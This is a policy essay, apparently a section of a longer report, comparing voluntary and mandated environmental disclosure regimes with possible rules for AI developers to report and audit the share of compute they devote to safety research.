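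A central pool would be easier to arrange. An auditor might need four full-time reviewers to examine a developer's sampled projects. If each reviewer cost $500,000 a year, auditing six companies would cost $12 million a year. The companies could pay into the pool in proportion to their R&D compute, and the expense would be negligible for each of them.

Re-checking would probably help most, because it also deals with part of the secrecy problem. The public may never see the details of a training run, but a second team of auditors could see them under the same confidentiality agreement as the first. Suppose the first team samples 780 projects in a year, the second reviews a random fifth of them, or 156, without knowing the first team's verdicts, and the two disagree about 16. If the second team is stricter on eight and more lenient on the other eight, the definition of capability work is probably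 too vague. If it is stricter on 15 of the 16, the first team has probably been too lenient with the company.

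## What voluntary reporting achieved

Companies published many voluntary environmental reports, but there is little evidence that pollution fell as a result. American power companies reported cuts in greenhouse gases to a government registry while their total emissions rose, and members of the chemical industry's best-known voluntary programme cut toxic emissions no faster than other firms. AI companies have also reported selectively, publishing far more about what their models can do than about how they use their compute. Voluntary reporting has been more useful for developing measures that lawmakers later adopted.

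### Why silence should give a company away

Economists have argued that companies will disclose information even if no law requires it. Suppose five developers devote 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 percent of their compute to safety, and the public knows these figures but not which developer each belongs to. If all five stay silent, people assume that each one is average, at 6 percent. The developer at 10 percent can improve its reputation by publishing its figure. The other four now average 5 percent, so the developer at 8 percent publishes too. The average of the remaining three is 4 percent, so the developer at 6 percent publishes, and the developer at 4 percent follows when the average falls to 3. Only the developer at 2 percent stays silent, and people can infer its figure because the other four have published theirs. Economists call this process unravelling.

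*Greenwash* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2011) traces the argument to the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, who showed in 1986 that readers can force full disclosure by assuming the worst about anything a company leaves out. This works only if readers can verify what a company publishes, know that it has the information, and notice when it stays silent. Publishing itself must also be no burden to the company. If the burden were as bad for each of the five developers as losing 2.5 percentage points of reputation, the developer at 6 percent would stay silent, because publishing would raise its reputation by only 2 points. The two below it would also stay silent.

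All of these conditions are doubtful for safety spending. Publishing a safety share takes staff time and reveals something about a company's strategy. A developer that has never sorted its computing jobs can truthfully say it doesn't know its share. Many readers misunderstood OpenAI's 20 percent pledge, so they may not notice what a competitor leaves out. Some investors may prefer a low figure.

The lack of verification is probably the most serious weakness of voluntary reporting. If a developer that spends 2 percent on safety can report 10 percent by relabeling other work, readers have no reason to believe a developer that really spends 10 percent, and that developer gains little by publishing its figure.

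### When punishing greenwashing backfires

Lyon and Maxwell use "greenwash" for misleading reports in which a company publishes good news and withholds bad news. For example, campaigners accused the cruise line Royal Caribbean of promoting its advanced wastewater treatment when it had installed the system on only 3 of its 26 ships.

In the model, a company has two activities, and each either succeeds or fails environmentally. The manager may learn a result early and can then publish or withhold it, but cannot lie about it. Investors, who decide what the company is worth, know how often companies of this type succeed and how often managers learn results early, but not what this manager has learned. If the manager publishes one success and nothing else, an activist investigates and may discover that the manager was hiding a failure. If so, the activist runs a campaign that costs the company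 money. The activist leaves companies that publish nothing alone.

Managers publish if they have only good news and keep quiet if they have only bad news. The choice is harder for a manager who knows of one success and one failure. Suppose a success is worth 10 and a failure 0, and managers have an even chance of learning each result early. The table applies Lyon and Maxwell's formulas to two companies with one success and one failure each. One is of a type that succeeds 80 percent of the time, and the other is of a type that succeeds 30 percent. Each number is the company's value minus the expected penalty, which is the chance of getting caught times the cost of the campaign.

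| What the manager publishes | 80% type, no penalty | 80% type, expected penalty of 10 | 30% type, no penalty | 30% type, expected penalty of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success and failure | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Success only | **16.7** | 8 | **11.8** | 3 |
| Nothing | 13.3 | **12.7** | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Without a penalty, both managers publish only the success. Investors pay more than 10 for a success published alone because the manager may not know the other result yet.

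The penalty stops both companies from greenwashing, but it makes the 30 percent company publish more and the 80 percent company, which has the better prospects, publish less. The 30 percent company publishes both results, because investors expect little from it and would value it at only 3.5 if it published nothing. The 80 percent company publishes nothing, because investors already expect it to do well.

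Companies' behavior varies more when penalties are weaker. With an expected penalty of 3, companies that succeed less than 30 percent of the time publish both results, those between about 46 and 82 percent greenwash, and those above about 92 percent say nothing. Companies between these ranges vary what they do. Lyon and Maxwell think this helps explain why some studies find that dirtier firms disclose more and others find that cleaner firms do.

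Companies have less reason to stay silent when they keep good records. If managers learned 90 percent of results early instead of half, the 80 percent company would respond to the penalty of 10 by publishing both results, because investors would suspect a silent manager of hiding something. Lyon and Maxwell see this as a reason for governments to encourage systems that track a firm's environmental impact. A log of computing jobs could have the same effect in AI, since a developer that keeps one can hardly claim not to know its safety share.

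The model fits a developer that publishes its interpretability budget and nothing else. It fits relabelling less well, because in the model everything a company publishes is true and everyone agrees on what counts as a success.

### Power companies that reported cuts

The US Department of Energy ran a voluntary registry, created under a 1992 law, where companies could report reductions in their greenhouse gas emissions. In *Strategic environmental disclosure*, Kim and Lyon (2011) compared the reductions that electricity companies reported with their actual emissions. They could do this because the companies also had to give a federal regulator detailed data on their fuel use.

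As a group, the companies in the registry reported reductions while their emissions rose. Emissions fell among the companies that did not take part. The University of Michigan's *Power companies turn on the greenwash* (2007), which describes an earlier version of the study, says actual emissions had increased in 323 of the 550 reports (59 percent).

Lyon said the companies were taking advantage of lax rules, not lying. They could report on the whole company or only on projects they chose. They could also measure a reduction against any year from 1987 to 1990, an average of those years, or a hypothetical figure. A company that cut emissions by 2 million tonnes at an old power station and opened a new one that emitted 5 million could report a reduction of 2 million tonnes, although its emissions had risen by 3 million.

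An AI developer could similarly announce that it had doubled its safety compute from 50 units to 100. If its total research compute grew from 1,000 units to 4,000 in the same year, the share going to safety would have fallen from 5 percent to 2.5 percent.

The companies that joined the registry were larger and faced growing demand, so their emissions would probably have risen anyway. Kim and Lyon also found that participation had no significant effect on changes in carbon intensity, the emissions per unit of electricity, which depends much less on growth. The registry therefore seems not to have affected how clean the companies were, but it gave the public a false impression of them.

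In 2006 the department changed its guidelines to require company-wide figures, which closed the largest loophole.

Loose rules like the registry's also let companies choose which kinds of impact to report. Marquis and Toffel (2012), in *When Do Firms Greenwash?*, describe firms that disclose their relatively harmless impacts to create "an impression of transparency". But some companies evidently see an advantage in candour. *Strategic Environmental Disclosure and Financial Materiality* (2024) cites earlier research in which firms disclosed bad environmental news as well as good, and evidence that greenwashing can backfire when people consider it untruthful.

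### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In October 1989 the main trade association of American chemical companies started a programme called Responsible Care. The Bhopal disaster had badly damaged the industry's reputation, and most of the public did not distinguish one chemical company from another. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox 2004) notes that when self-regulation fails, the whole industry often suffers. A careful company therefore has a reason to want its competitors to improve. AI developers have the same reason, since a disaster at one of them could bring strict rules for all.

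Members of the association had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets. A company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by redesigning a chemical process or using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. Nobody outside the company had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association never expelled a member for falling short during the programme's first decade.

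In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) tested whether members reduced pollution faster than other companies. They used the Toxics Release Inventory's data on 3,606 plants at about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with the emissions expected from a plant of its size in the same branch of the industry.

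Members polluted more than comparable companies when the programme began, and they improved no faster afterwards. In the main comparison they improved more slowly. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for permanent differences between companies, but that estimate relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The analysis also explained little of the variation between companies, because emissions often change suddenly when a plant installs new equipment or has an accident.

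The chemical industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully have advertised a large reduction. An outsider would have needed figures from non-members to see that Responsible Care had probably added little. Non-members began to improve faster after 1990, possibly because of Responsible Care, which King and Lenox suggest may have drawn public attention to them.

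Companies with poor records had good reason to join, because membership made them look like everyone else. A voluntary label for AI developers that "invest responsibly in safety" would have the same weakness if each company assessed itself.

In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the programme's defenders replied that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that members now had to follow a security programme with third-party verification.

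King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear companies regulated one another. Joseph Rees credited the institute with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute was backed by a government regulator. It twice gave the regulator its assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. The nuclear industry also had few companies and little competition. Frontier AI has few companies too, but they compete fiercely, and no American regulator has comparable power over them.

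### AI companies' promises to the White House

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined the following year. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect the files that make up a trained model, and research risks to society. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

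The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80, while Apple scored 13. The average for protecting model files was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

One question, on whether a company empowered its trust and safety team, came close to covering safety effort. Wang and colleagues accepted documents showing that the team had adequate resources or real authority. Only Google and Inflection passed, and both did so by showing authority, for example by involving the team in decisions before a launch, rather than by publishing a budget. OpenAI, the top scorer, failed this question.

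These scores measure what companies published, and a company may have kept a promise without publishing proof. Apart from a commitment to public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish anything, and some have good reasons not to discuss security publicly. The scores can also overstate compliance. The average for labelling AI-made images and sound was 92 percent, largely because companies that made no such models passed automatically.

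The scores also don't show whether the promises changed anything, since a company could pass by doing what it had already planned. The White House had not set up any way to monitor the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did for each promise, perhaps six months after making it. Signatories of the White House Accord of 2026 went further in one respect by agreeing to hire outside auditors.

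### The rise and fall of transparency scores

Researchers at Stanford and other universities run the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on how much they disclose. Its history includes the best example of voluntary reporting helping, but also gives reason to doubt that the benefits last.

The first edition, in 2023, gave ten companies an average of 37 points out of 100. For the second, in 2024, the researchers asked companies to submit reports answering the index's questions, and 14 did. On average, each company published new information on about 17 of the 100 questions, which most of them could evidently have disclosed earlier. Several revealed for the first time how much compute they had used for training. The average score rose to 58.

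*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the index's first edition also contributed to the European Union's transparency requirements for general-purpose AI models. The researchers are describing their own influence, so others might give the index less credit. But legislators have to define what they want companies to disclose, and a list of 100 questions that researchers have already tried on real companies makes that easier.

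In 2025 the average fell to 41, and only 7 companies submitted reports. Part of the fall came from harder questions. Of the 100 questions, 55 were new and only 9 stayed the same. The companies in the index had also changed. But companies can withdraw voluntary disclosures at any time, and some did disclose less. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs published the compute and energy it used for training, but it did not do so in 2025.

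Companies disclosed the least about inputs, meaning the data, compute and other resources that go into a model. They averaged 27 percent of the available points on inputs, against 46 percent on the model itself and 49 percent on how people use it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned three points or fewer out of 34 for inputs. In September 2026 Anthropic went well beyond this level of disclosure by publishing its 6 percent figure.

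One input question is how a company allocates compute among the teams that build and release its model. At least one company must have answered it, because the highest input score was the maximum of 34. A split by team would be a good start, but it might not reveal the share that goes to safety.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were all in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little to gain from an excellent one. If so, unravelling has stopped short of full disclosure.

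### Who would publish a low number first

Suppose the public thinks one developer devotes 15 percent of its compute to safety and a competitor devotes 5 percent, when the true figures are 6 and 2. If the first developer publishes its figure, people will be disappointed in it, while the competitor stays silent and keeps its reputation for devoting 5 percent. A careful reader would also lower their estimate for the competitor, but few readers are that careful.

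Lyon and Maxwell describe a similar case among oil companies. Activists at the 2002 Earth Summit in Johannesburg gave BP a mock award for greenwashing because it advertised its investments in renewable energy and left out its oil exploration. Exxon, for years one of the most vocal climate sceptics, attracted less attention. BP's selective claims were not honest disclosure, but a manager at another oil company could reasonably have concluded that it was safer to say nothing.

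Anthropic took this risk when it published a figure that sounds small beside OpenAI's promised 20 percent. It is too early to know whether Anthropic lost any recruits or customers as a result. The figure may have helped its reputation among people who know that its competitors have published nothing comparable.

Developers could reduce the risk by publishing together. For example, six companies could agree on a definition, send their figures to an outside body, and let it publish them all once four had reported. No company would have to publish first, and readers could see whether 6 percent was high or low. An industry association would struggle to punish companies that refused to take part, partly because antitrust rules often limit such penalties, as King and Lenox point out.

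Outsiders can make it harder for companies to stay silent. In 2025 the transparency index scored six companies that had not submitted reports, using what they had made public, but it gave no score to ten others that did not take part, including Microsoft and Nvidia. Listing those ten with blank rows would have made their silence easier to notice. Large customers could also ask a developer what share of its effort goes to safety before signing a contract. The three most transparent companies in the index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, though they may be more open for other reasons.

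Critics' responses also affect whether companies disclose. In the numerical example, the 80 percent company benefits from silence because investors give it the benefit of the doubt. If they assumed that a silent company had failed twice, it would gain nothing by staying silent, and the manager would do better to publish both results. Critics who want more disclosure should therefore be harder on a developer that publishes nothing than on one that publishes a low figure. They also need a way to tell an accurate 6 percent from an inflated 15 percent, or their pressure will mostly encourage relabelling.

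## What mandated reporting achieved

Compulsory reporting has a better record than voluntary reporting. After American and British laws made companies publish their greenhouse gas emissions, the companies or plants covered cut emissions by roughly 7 to 8 percent relative to those not covered. But some power companies seem to have shifted pollution to plants too small to report, and European investment funds changed their labels as the rules changed. Governments have since weakened or dropped several mandates. The main AI laws in California, New York and the European Union don't require developers to publish how much of their effort goes to safety.

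### American factories and power plants

In 2010 the United States began requiring large industrial sites to measure their greenhouse gas emissions and report them to the EPA under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program. Most sites had to report if they emitted at least 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or the equivalent in other gases. The program did not limit emissions.

Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, compared American industrial sites with Canadian ones from 2010 to 2013, leaving out power plants. The EPA first published the American figures in January 2012, whereas large Canadian sites had been disclosing theirs since 2004. The method subtracts one change from another:

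effect of publication = change at American sites − change at Canadian sites

Tomar found that American sites cut their emissions by 7.9 percent relative to Canadian ones after the EPA published the data. A recession that hit both countries equally would not affect this comparison.

The sites started measuring their emissions two years before the public saw the figures, so Tomar could also test whether measurement alone made a difference. Emissions did not fall significantly while only the EPA had the figures. This result is less certain than the main one because Tomar had to estimate the sites' 2008 and 2009 emissions. But it suggests that a safety share seen only by a regulator may not change much.

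The cuts seem to have been real. They came mostly from industries such as cement, which can't easily move production abroad, and American companies increased their investment relative to Canadian ones. Still, only about a tenth of the observations come from Canada, and fracking was making natural gas cheaper in the United States. Tomar adjusted for regional gas prices, but this may not remove the whole effect. The sites also certified their own reports. The EPA ran electronic checks and could fine a site up to $37,500 a day, but at the time of the study it had never taken enforcement action under the programme.

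Power plants had to report too. *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Yang, Muller and Liang, 2021) compared plants inside and outside the programme between 2004 and 2018. The plants' emissions were already public, but only in databases that took work to find and clean. Plants in the programme cut their emissions per unit of electricity by 7 percent compared with the others. Other versions of the calculation gave reductions from just under 4 percent to just over 10 percent.

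However, Yang and colleagues found no fall in the average emission rate, across all their plants, of companies that owned plants in the programme. At these companies' smaller plants, which did not have to report, emission rates rose by 25 to 56 percent compared with plants whose owners did not report at all. Yang and colleagues conclude that owners moved emissions to where the public would not see them.

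The shift can hardly have cancelled out the whole cut, though. If a company cuts a large plant's emissions by 7 percent from 1 million tonnes, it saves 70,000 tonnes. A 56 percent rise at a small plant that emits 16,000 tonnes adds only about 9,000 tonnes and takes the plant almost to the reporting threshold. The company-wide estimate is also too imprecise to rule out a fall of about 6 percent, because 93 percent of the observations behind it belong to companies in the programme, which leaves few others to compare them with.

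An AI law could create a similar gap if it covered only the chips a developer owns. The developer could move capability research to rented chips, and its reported safety share would rise.

Bauckloh, Klein and colleagues found that companies in the programme improved their carbon intensity (emissions relative to the size of the business) but did not reduce their absolute emissions compared with other companies. A law on safety effort should therefore ask for both the share of effort that goes to safety and the amount, since a developer can raise the share just by doing less capability research.

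### British listed companies

From October 2013, Britain required companies listed on the main stock exchanges to publish their total greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared these companies with listed companies in other European Union countries from 2009 to 2018. The British companies cut their emissions by about 8 percent relative to the others, and their profit margins did not change significantly.

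Emissions data are unusually reliable here because the European carbon trading system required independent verifiers to check each site, both before and after the British law. Those figures were already public. The law added a total for each company, in a document that investors read. More than two thirds of the British companies in the study had already been volunteering information to the Carbon Disclosure Project, which had no binding standards for what they reported.

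The law also made companies report on other environmental matters, and Downar and colleagues can't separate the effects of the different requirements. The carbon trading system entered a new phase in the same year, although they think this affected British and other companies alike. A company could also have moved production outside Europe, which the study's data didn't cover, or started buying electricity that it used to generate itself.

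| Study | Who had to report | Compared with | Estimated change | Was the information new? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomar | American industrial sites | Canadian sites | Emissions down 7.9% | Mostly |
| Yang and colleagues | American power plants | Plants outside the programme | Emissions per unit of electricity down 7% | No, but it became easier to find |
| Downar and colleagues | British listed companies | Listed companies in other EU countries | Emissions down about 8% | No, but company totals were easier to see |

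Three studies with different comparison groups and different weaknesses found similar effects, which is decent evidence that mandates work. The effect is modest, however. A law that raised a safety share of 6 percent by 8 percent would bring it to about 6.5 percent.

### Why publication changed behaviour

Tomar thinks managers used the published data to compare their sites with their competitors'. The best evidence comes from the delay in publication, because in 2012 managers could see their competitors' emissions for 2010 but not yet for 2011. Sites that looked dirty beside their neighbours in the 2010 data cut their emissions more in 2012, while the 2011 data did not predict which sites would cut. If dirty sites had just been catching up with better technology, the newer data should have predicted the cuts at least as well.

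The spread of emissions among sites in the same industry also fell by 20 to 31 percent, depending on how Tomar measured it. Sites whose owners regularly looked up other companies' financial filings cut their emissions by about 7 percent more than the rest.

Fear of legislation probably mattered as well. Sites in states whose senators supported climate laws made cuts about 5 percent larger, perhaps because their managers hoped to prevent stricter rules.

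The evidence on investors is mixed. Tomar found no strong sign of pressure from them. Yang and colleagues found a 10 percent cut at power plants owned by publicly traded companies and a 6 percent cut at the rest, and attribute the difference to shareholders. But when they tested that difference directly, it was statistically significant only for companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Those companies differ from others in many ways besides their shareholders, so the study can't show that shareholders caused the larger cuts.

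Comparison with competitors might work less well for AI safety. The EPA often published figures for individual boilers and furnaces, which an engineer could learn from. A developer who saw only a competitor's overall safety share would learn that the competitor spends more, but not on what. Separate figures for monitoring, testing and alignment research would be more useful.

A factory that copies a cleaner competitor may also save fuel, whereas a developer that matches a competitor's larger safety budget mostly just spends more. Comparison could even lower safety budgets. A developer that devotes 12 percent of its compute to safety might decide to do less after discovering that its competitors devote 3 percent.

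Jiang, Kang and Liang suggest in *The Externalities of Mandatory ESG Disclosure* that compulsory reporting may also lead companies to favour conspicuous ESG activities over longer-term ones. If AI developers had to report safety compute, they would have more reason to run large safety experiments and less reason to hire theorists, who use very little compute.

### European funds that changed their labels

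In March 2021 the European Union began requiring fund managers to disclose how sustainable their funds are. Managers classify their own funds under the regulation. Funds whose objective is sustainable investment fall under Article 9, those that promote environmental or social characteristics fall under Article 8, and most others fall under Article 6.

At first, fund managers mostly moved funds into greener categories under the EU's Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation (SFDR). Morningstar's *713 Funds Alter SFDR Status in Just Three Months* counted 652 funds that went from Article 6 to Article 8 in the second quarter of 2022. Some managers had changed how they chose investments, in a few cases completely.

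More detailed disclosure rules were due in January 2023, and *SFDR Article 8 and Article 9 Funds* (Bioy, Wang and Carabia, 2023) found that managers had moved 307 funds from Article 9, the greenest category, to Article 8 since September. These funds held €175 billion, about 40 percent of the money in Article 9. Articles 8 and 9 together still covered 55 percent of the assets in European funds, so being in either category did little to distinguish a fund.

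The managers who moved their funds out of Article 9 may have been correcting an honest mistake or responding sensibly to clearer rules. But anyone who measured sustainable investment by the size of that category would have seen a collapse, even if the funds had sold no shares.

Managers also had a reason to put green words in their funds' names. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) found in *Fund names* (2025) that funds drew in extra money after adding such words. Its May 2024 guidelines had already set conditions for using them. A fund with "sustainable" in its name, for example, should invest at least 80 percent of its money in line with its environmental or social aims and exclude certain fossil fuel companies. Existing funds had a year to comply.

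ESMA (2025) then examined the notices that 25 large managers had sent to shareholders about 924 funds. About two thirds of the funds changed their names, and more than half changed their investment policies. Among the renamed funds, 61 percent dropped every term the guidelines covered. Nearly half of those adopted a vaguer word instead, such as "Screened", "Select" or "Committed".

Funds with environmental or sustainability terms in their names held €17.4 billion of the excluded fossil fuel investments. Renaming alone reduced that total to €5.9 billion, as funds dropped these terms from their names but kept the investments. The more of the excluded investments a fund held, the more likely it was to change its name.

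The funds that kept their green names reduced their holdings in the excluded companies by more than 40 percent, or about €5 billion, while funds that dropped green terms from their names sold only about €500 million. ESMA cautions that the sales had started before the final guidelines came out, and that some happened because investors were withdrawing money. The guidelines clearly made fund names more accurate, but it is less clear how much they changed what the funds owned.

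The number of funds with such terms in their names fell from 4,000 in early 2024 to 3,300 in the third quarter of 2025, according to ESMA (2026). A strict legal definition of safety work would probably have a similar effect on AI developers. The share of effort they report as safety work might fall in the first year even if they cut none of that work.

### The European green share of capital spending

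The European Union already requires many large companies to report the percentage of their capital spending that is environmentally sustainable, a figure much like a safety share. They calculate it using the EU taxonomy, a legal list of economic activities with detailed tests for each. An activity is "eligible" if it is on the list and "aligned" if it also passes its tests, which means that it contributes substantially to an environmental goal, does no significant harm to the others and meets minimum social standards.

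green share of capital spending = capital spending on aligned activities ÷ all capital spending

The law defines the denominator as closely as the numerator. According to the legal text reproduced in PwC's *Content of KPIs to be disclosed by non-financial undertakings*, the denominator covers everything the company added to its tangible and intangible assets during the year, before depreciation, so companies can't raise the share by leaving out a factory that would lower it.

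Suppose a company invests €100 million in a year. It spends €40 million on a wind farm that passes the tests, €20 million on renovating a building that is on the list but fails the energy test, and €40 million on a gas plant that doesn't qualify. Its eligible share is 60 percent and its aligned share is 40 percent.

The two-stage test would be useful for AI because, with only a list of safety activities, a developer could do the work badly and still count it. Under a safety taxonomy, testing whether a model can help with biological weapons might be eligible, but it would be aligned only if the testers finished before release and had access to the model without its safeguards. Someone would have to write such criteria for every activity and keep them up to date, which is harder in AI than in construction because a criterion that is demanding this year may be trivial next year.

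Companies can also count spending on a plan to make an activity pass later. Under these rules, Siemens, the German industrial group, counts €3 million of operating costs as aligned because they belong to a plan for low-energy buildings, which it expects to finish by its 2028 financial year. This makes sense for buildings, which take years to construct, but a similar provision for AI safety would let developers take credit for research plans, which are much easier to abandon than a half-finished building.

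KPMG's *Between regulation and reality* (2025) found that, even under detailed rules, companies' reports still differed greatly from each other, though they had become more consistent from year to year. It also found that utilities classed an average of 80 percent of their capital spending as aligned, more than any other sector. A power company that builds wind farms gets a high score by doing its normal business, so the share is little evidence of extra effort. Similarly, a small laboratory that does only interpretability research could report a safety share of 100 percent, but that would be a poor reason to rank it above a large developer.

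The European Union has made the taxonomy less demanding. HSF Kramer's *Omnibus update EU taxonomy delegated act enters into force* reports that the simplified rules took effect on 28 January 2026. They cut the number of data points by about 64 percent for non-financial companies and 89 percent for financial ones, according to WPK's *Sustainability delegated act on the Taxonomy Regulation in the Official Journal* (2026).

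The amended law, published on EUR-Lex, exempts companies from assessing activities that together make up less than 10 percent of the total. This is reasonable for a manufacturer with a few minor sidelines, but the same exemption would badly undermine reporting on safety's share of AI developers' work. Anthropic puts safety at about 6 percent of its research compute, so a developer in its position could skip the assessment altogether.

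### Mandates that governments weakened

The European Union scaled back its wider sustainability reporting rules along with the taxonomy. In 2022 it adopted a directive that would have made tens of thousands of companies publish sustainability reports. In December 2025 its lawmakers agreed to limit the requirement to companies with more than 1,000 employees and over €450 million in annual turnover. They also dropped the plan to move eventually from limited assurance, the lighter check, to reasonable assurance.

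The US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule in March 2024 that would have made listed companies report climate risks and, in some cases, emissions. It suspended the rule a month later, while opponents challenged it in court. In March 2025 the commission stopped defending the rule, which companies had spent years preparing for but never had to follow.

In September 2025 the EPA proposed to end reporting for most of the industries covered by the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program. Without new data, managers would no longer be able to compare their sites with competitors'. Tomar's evidence suggests that these comparisons were a large part of why the programme worked.

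California passed two climate disclosure laws in 2023. SB 253 requires companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in revenue to report their emissions, starting in 2026. SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to report their climate-related financial risk. A federal appeals court blocked enforcement of SB 261 in November 2025 while it considered a challenge from business groups, who argue that the state is forcing companies to speak on a controversial subject. AI developers could make the same argument against a law that required them to publish a safety share, particularly if they disputed the law's definition of safety.

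A reporting mandate can therefore disappear within a few years, just as voluntary disclosures can. But a company that has built the records for a compulsory report can keep using them after the mandate ends.

### What AI laws require

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies most fully to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with over 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has similar requirements and takes effect in January 2027.

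The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to addressing safety effort. The code is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories promise that their management will oversee the resources given to the people responsible for managing severe risks, and that these resources will be appropriate. The resources listed in the code are staff, money, information and computing power.

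| | Figure for safety effort | Outside check | Penalties for false statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | None | No compulsory audit, but developers must say how they use outside assessors | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | None | No compulsory audit | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
| EU code of practice and AI Act | None, but resources must be appropriate | Outside evaluation of some models, not of spending | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for misleading information given to regulators |

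"Appropriate" is a weak standard without a number, because a developer could call it appropriate to devote either 1 percent or 20 percent of its compute to safety. Regulators could make the clause more useful by asking each signatory how much staff time, money and compute it provided and how it decided that this was enough. The AI Act lets them demand information and fine a company that supplies misleading answers. But the public might not see the answers, and Tomar's results suggest that private reporting alone may have little effect.

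SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk could also apply to voluntary figures. If a developer announced that 20 percent of its compute went to preventing catastrophes when the true figure was 2 percent, California's attorney general could probably sue. The case would be much harder if the developer had reached 20 percent by counting mixed-purpose work. The law exempts good-faith statements that are reasonable in the circumstances, and the developer could argue that it had applied its own published definition. A legal definition of safety effort would remove much of that defence.

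Congress has not passed a comparable law. A pending bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would make developers submit advanced models to a testing programme run by the Department of Energy. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. A developer that released a model without complying would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill deals with what models can do and would not require developers to report how much of their effort goes to safety.

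With a fairly small amendment to SB 53, the state could require large developers to add a compute breakdown, with an outside auditor's conclusion on it, to the framework they already have to publish and keep current. Legislators would still have to decide what counts as safety, which the present law avoids.

### Securities filings

A company that sells shares to the American public must describe its business and finances in a prospectus, where false statements are riskier than in a blog post. Anthropic's prospectus gives outsiders new information about compute, but less about safety.

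*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool". The company allocates this pool among research, model development, customers and internal use, and says demand for compute has historically exceeded the available supply. The list has no separate entry for safety, which presumably falls under research and perhaps internal use.

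If compute is fungible, as Anthropic describes it, the share used for safety can change quickly. A developer could give its safety researchers thousands of extra chips in the week of a measurement and take them back afterwards. A developer with a single pool of chips would also find it harder to claim that it had none to spare for safety than one with separate chips for each purpose, because it chooses how much to give to each use.

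Gan also calculates from one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, apparently Anthropic's, that at least 73 percent of its compute spending did not go to serving paying customers. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and 73 percent of that is about $6.5 billion. If all of this was research compute, and the 6 percent safety share that Anthropic measured in July was typical of the whole period, safety research used about $390 million of compute in six months. Both assumptions are shaky. For example, the $6.5 billion may include the cost of serving Claude's free users. This estimate would be unnecessary if the accounts listed safety compute separately.

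Putting such a line in a prospectus would give the company strong reasons to get it right. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement, the legal filing that contains the prospectus, includes a materially false statement or omits a fact that readers needed in order not to be misled. They do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. Directors and the banks that sold the shares can also be liable, unless they show that they investigated with reasonable care. For false statements in later reports, investors usually have to prove that the company knew they were false or was reckless, which is much harder.

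This liability would deter developers from inventing a number more than from inflating one. Courts tend to dismiss general phrases, such as "committed to safety", as too vague for an investor to rely on. A percentage is specific enough to be false, but a developer could argue that classifying preference training as safety was a matter of opinion. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. A developer that reported a safety share of 25 percent would therefore be wise to disclose if half of that was mixed-purpose work.

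Securities law also protects only investors. To win damages, they generally have to show that the misstatement affected the value of their shares. If a developer overstated how much of its effort went to safety and its stock price did not move when the truth came out, investors would have lost little. Researchers who had joined the company because of the overstated figure, or legislators who had shelved a bill because of it, would have no claim under these laws.

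## What a verified share would show about safety

An accurate safety share would show how much a developer puts into safety work, but not whether the work succeeds. Researchers have nevertheless proposed targets of a quarter to a third, and others would cap capability research instead of setting a minimum for safety. The share is most useful for catching broken promises and tracking one developer over time.

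### Proposed targets

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) proposed the best-known target in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*. They called on major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. At the time, only an estimated 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety. They argued that bigger models would not solve problems like false but convincing answers, so researchers had to work on those problems directly. They did not know whether technical work could solve them in time, but thought more research might help because there had been so little.

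Their list of nine research areas is broad and includes reducing bias and defending against AI-assisted attacks. The invented developer reports spending 5 percent of its budget on safety under a narrow definition and 25 percent under a loose one, so a third could be a very hard target or a fairly easy one, depending on the definition.

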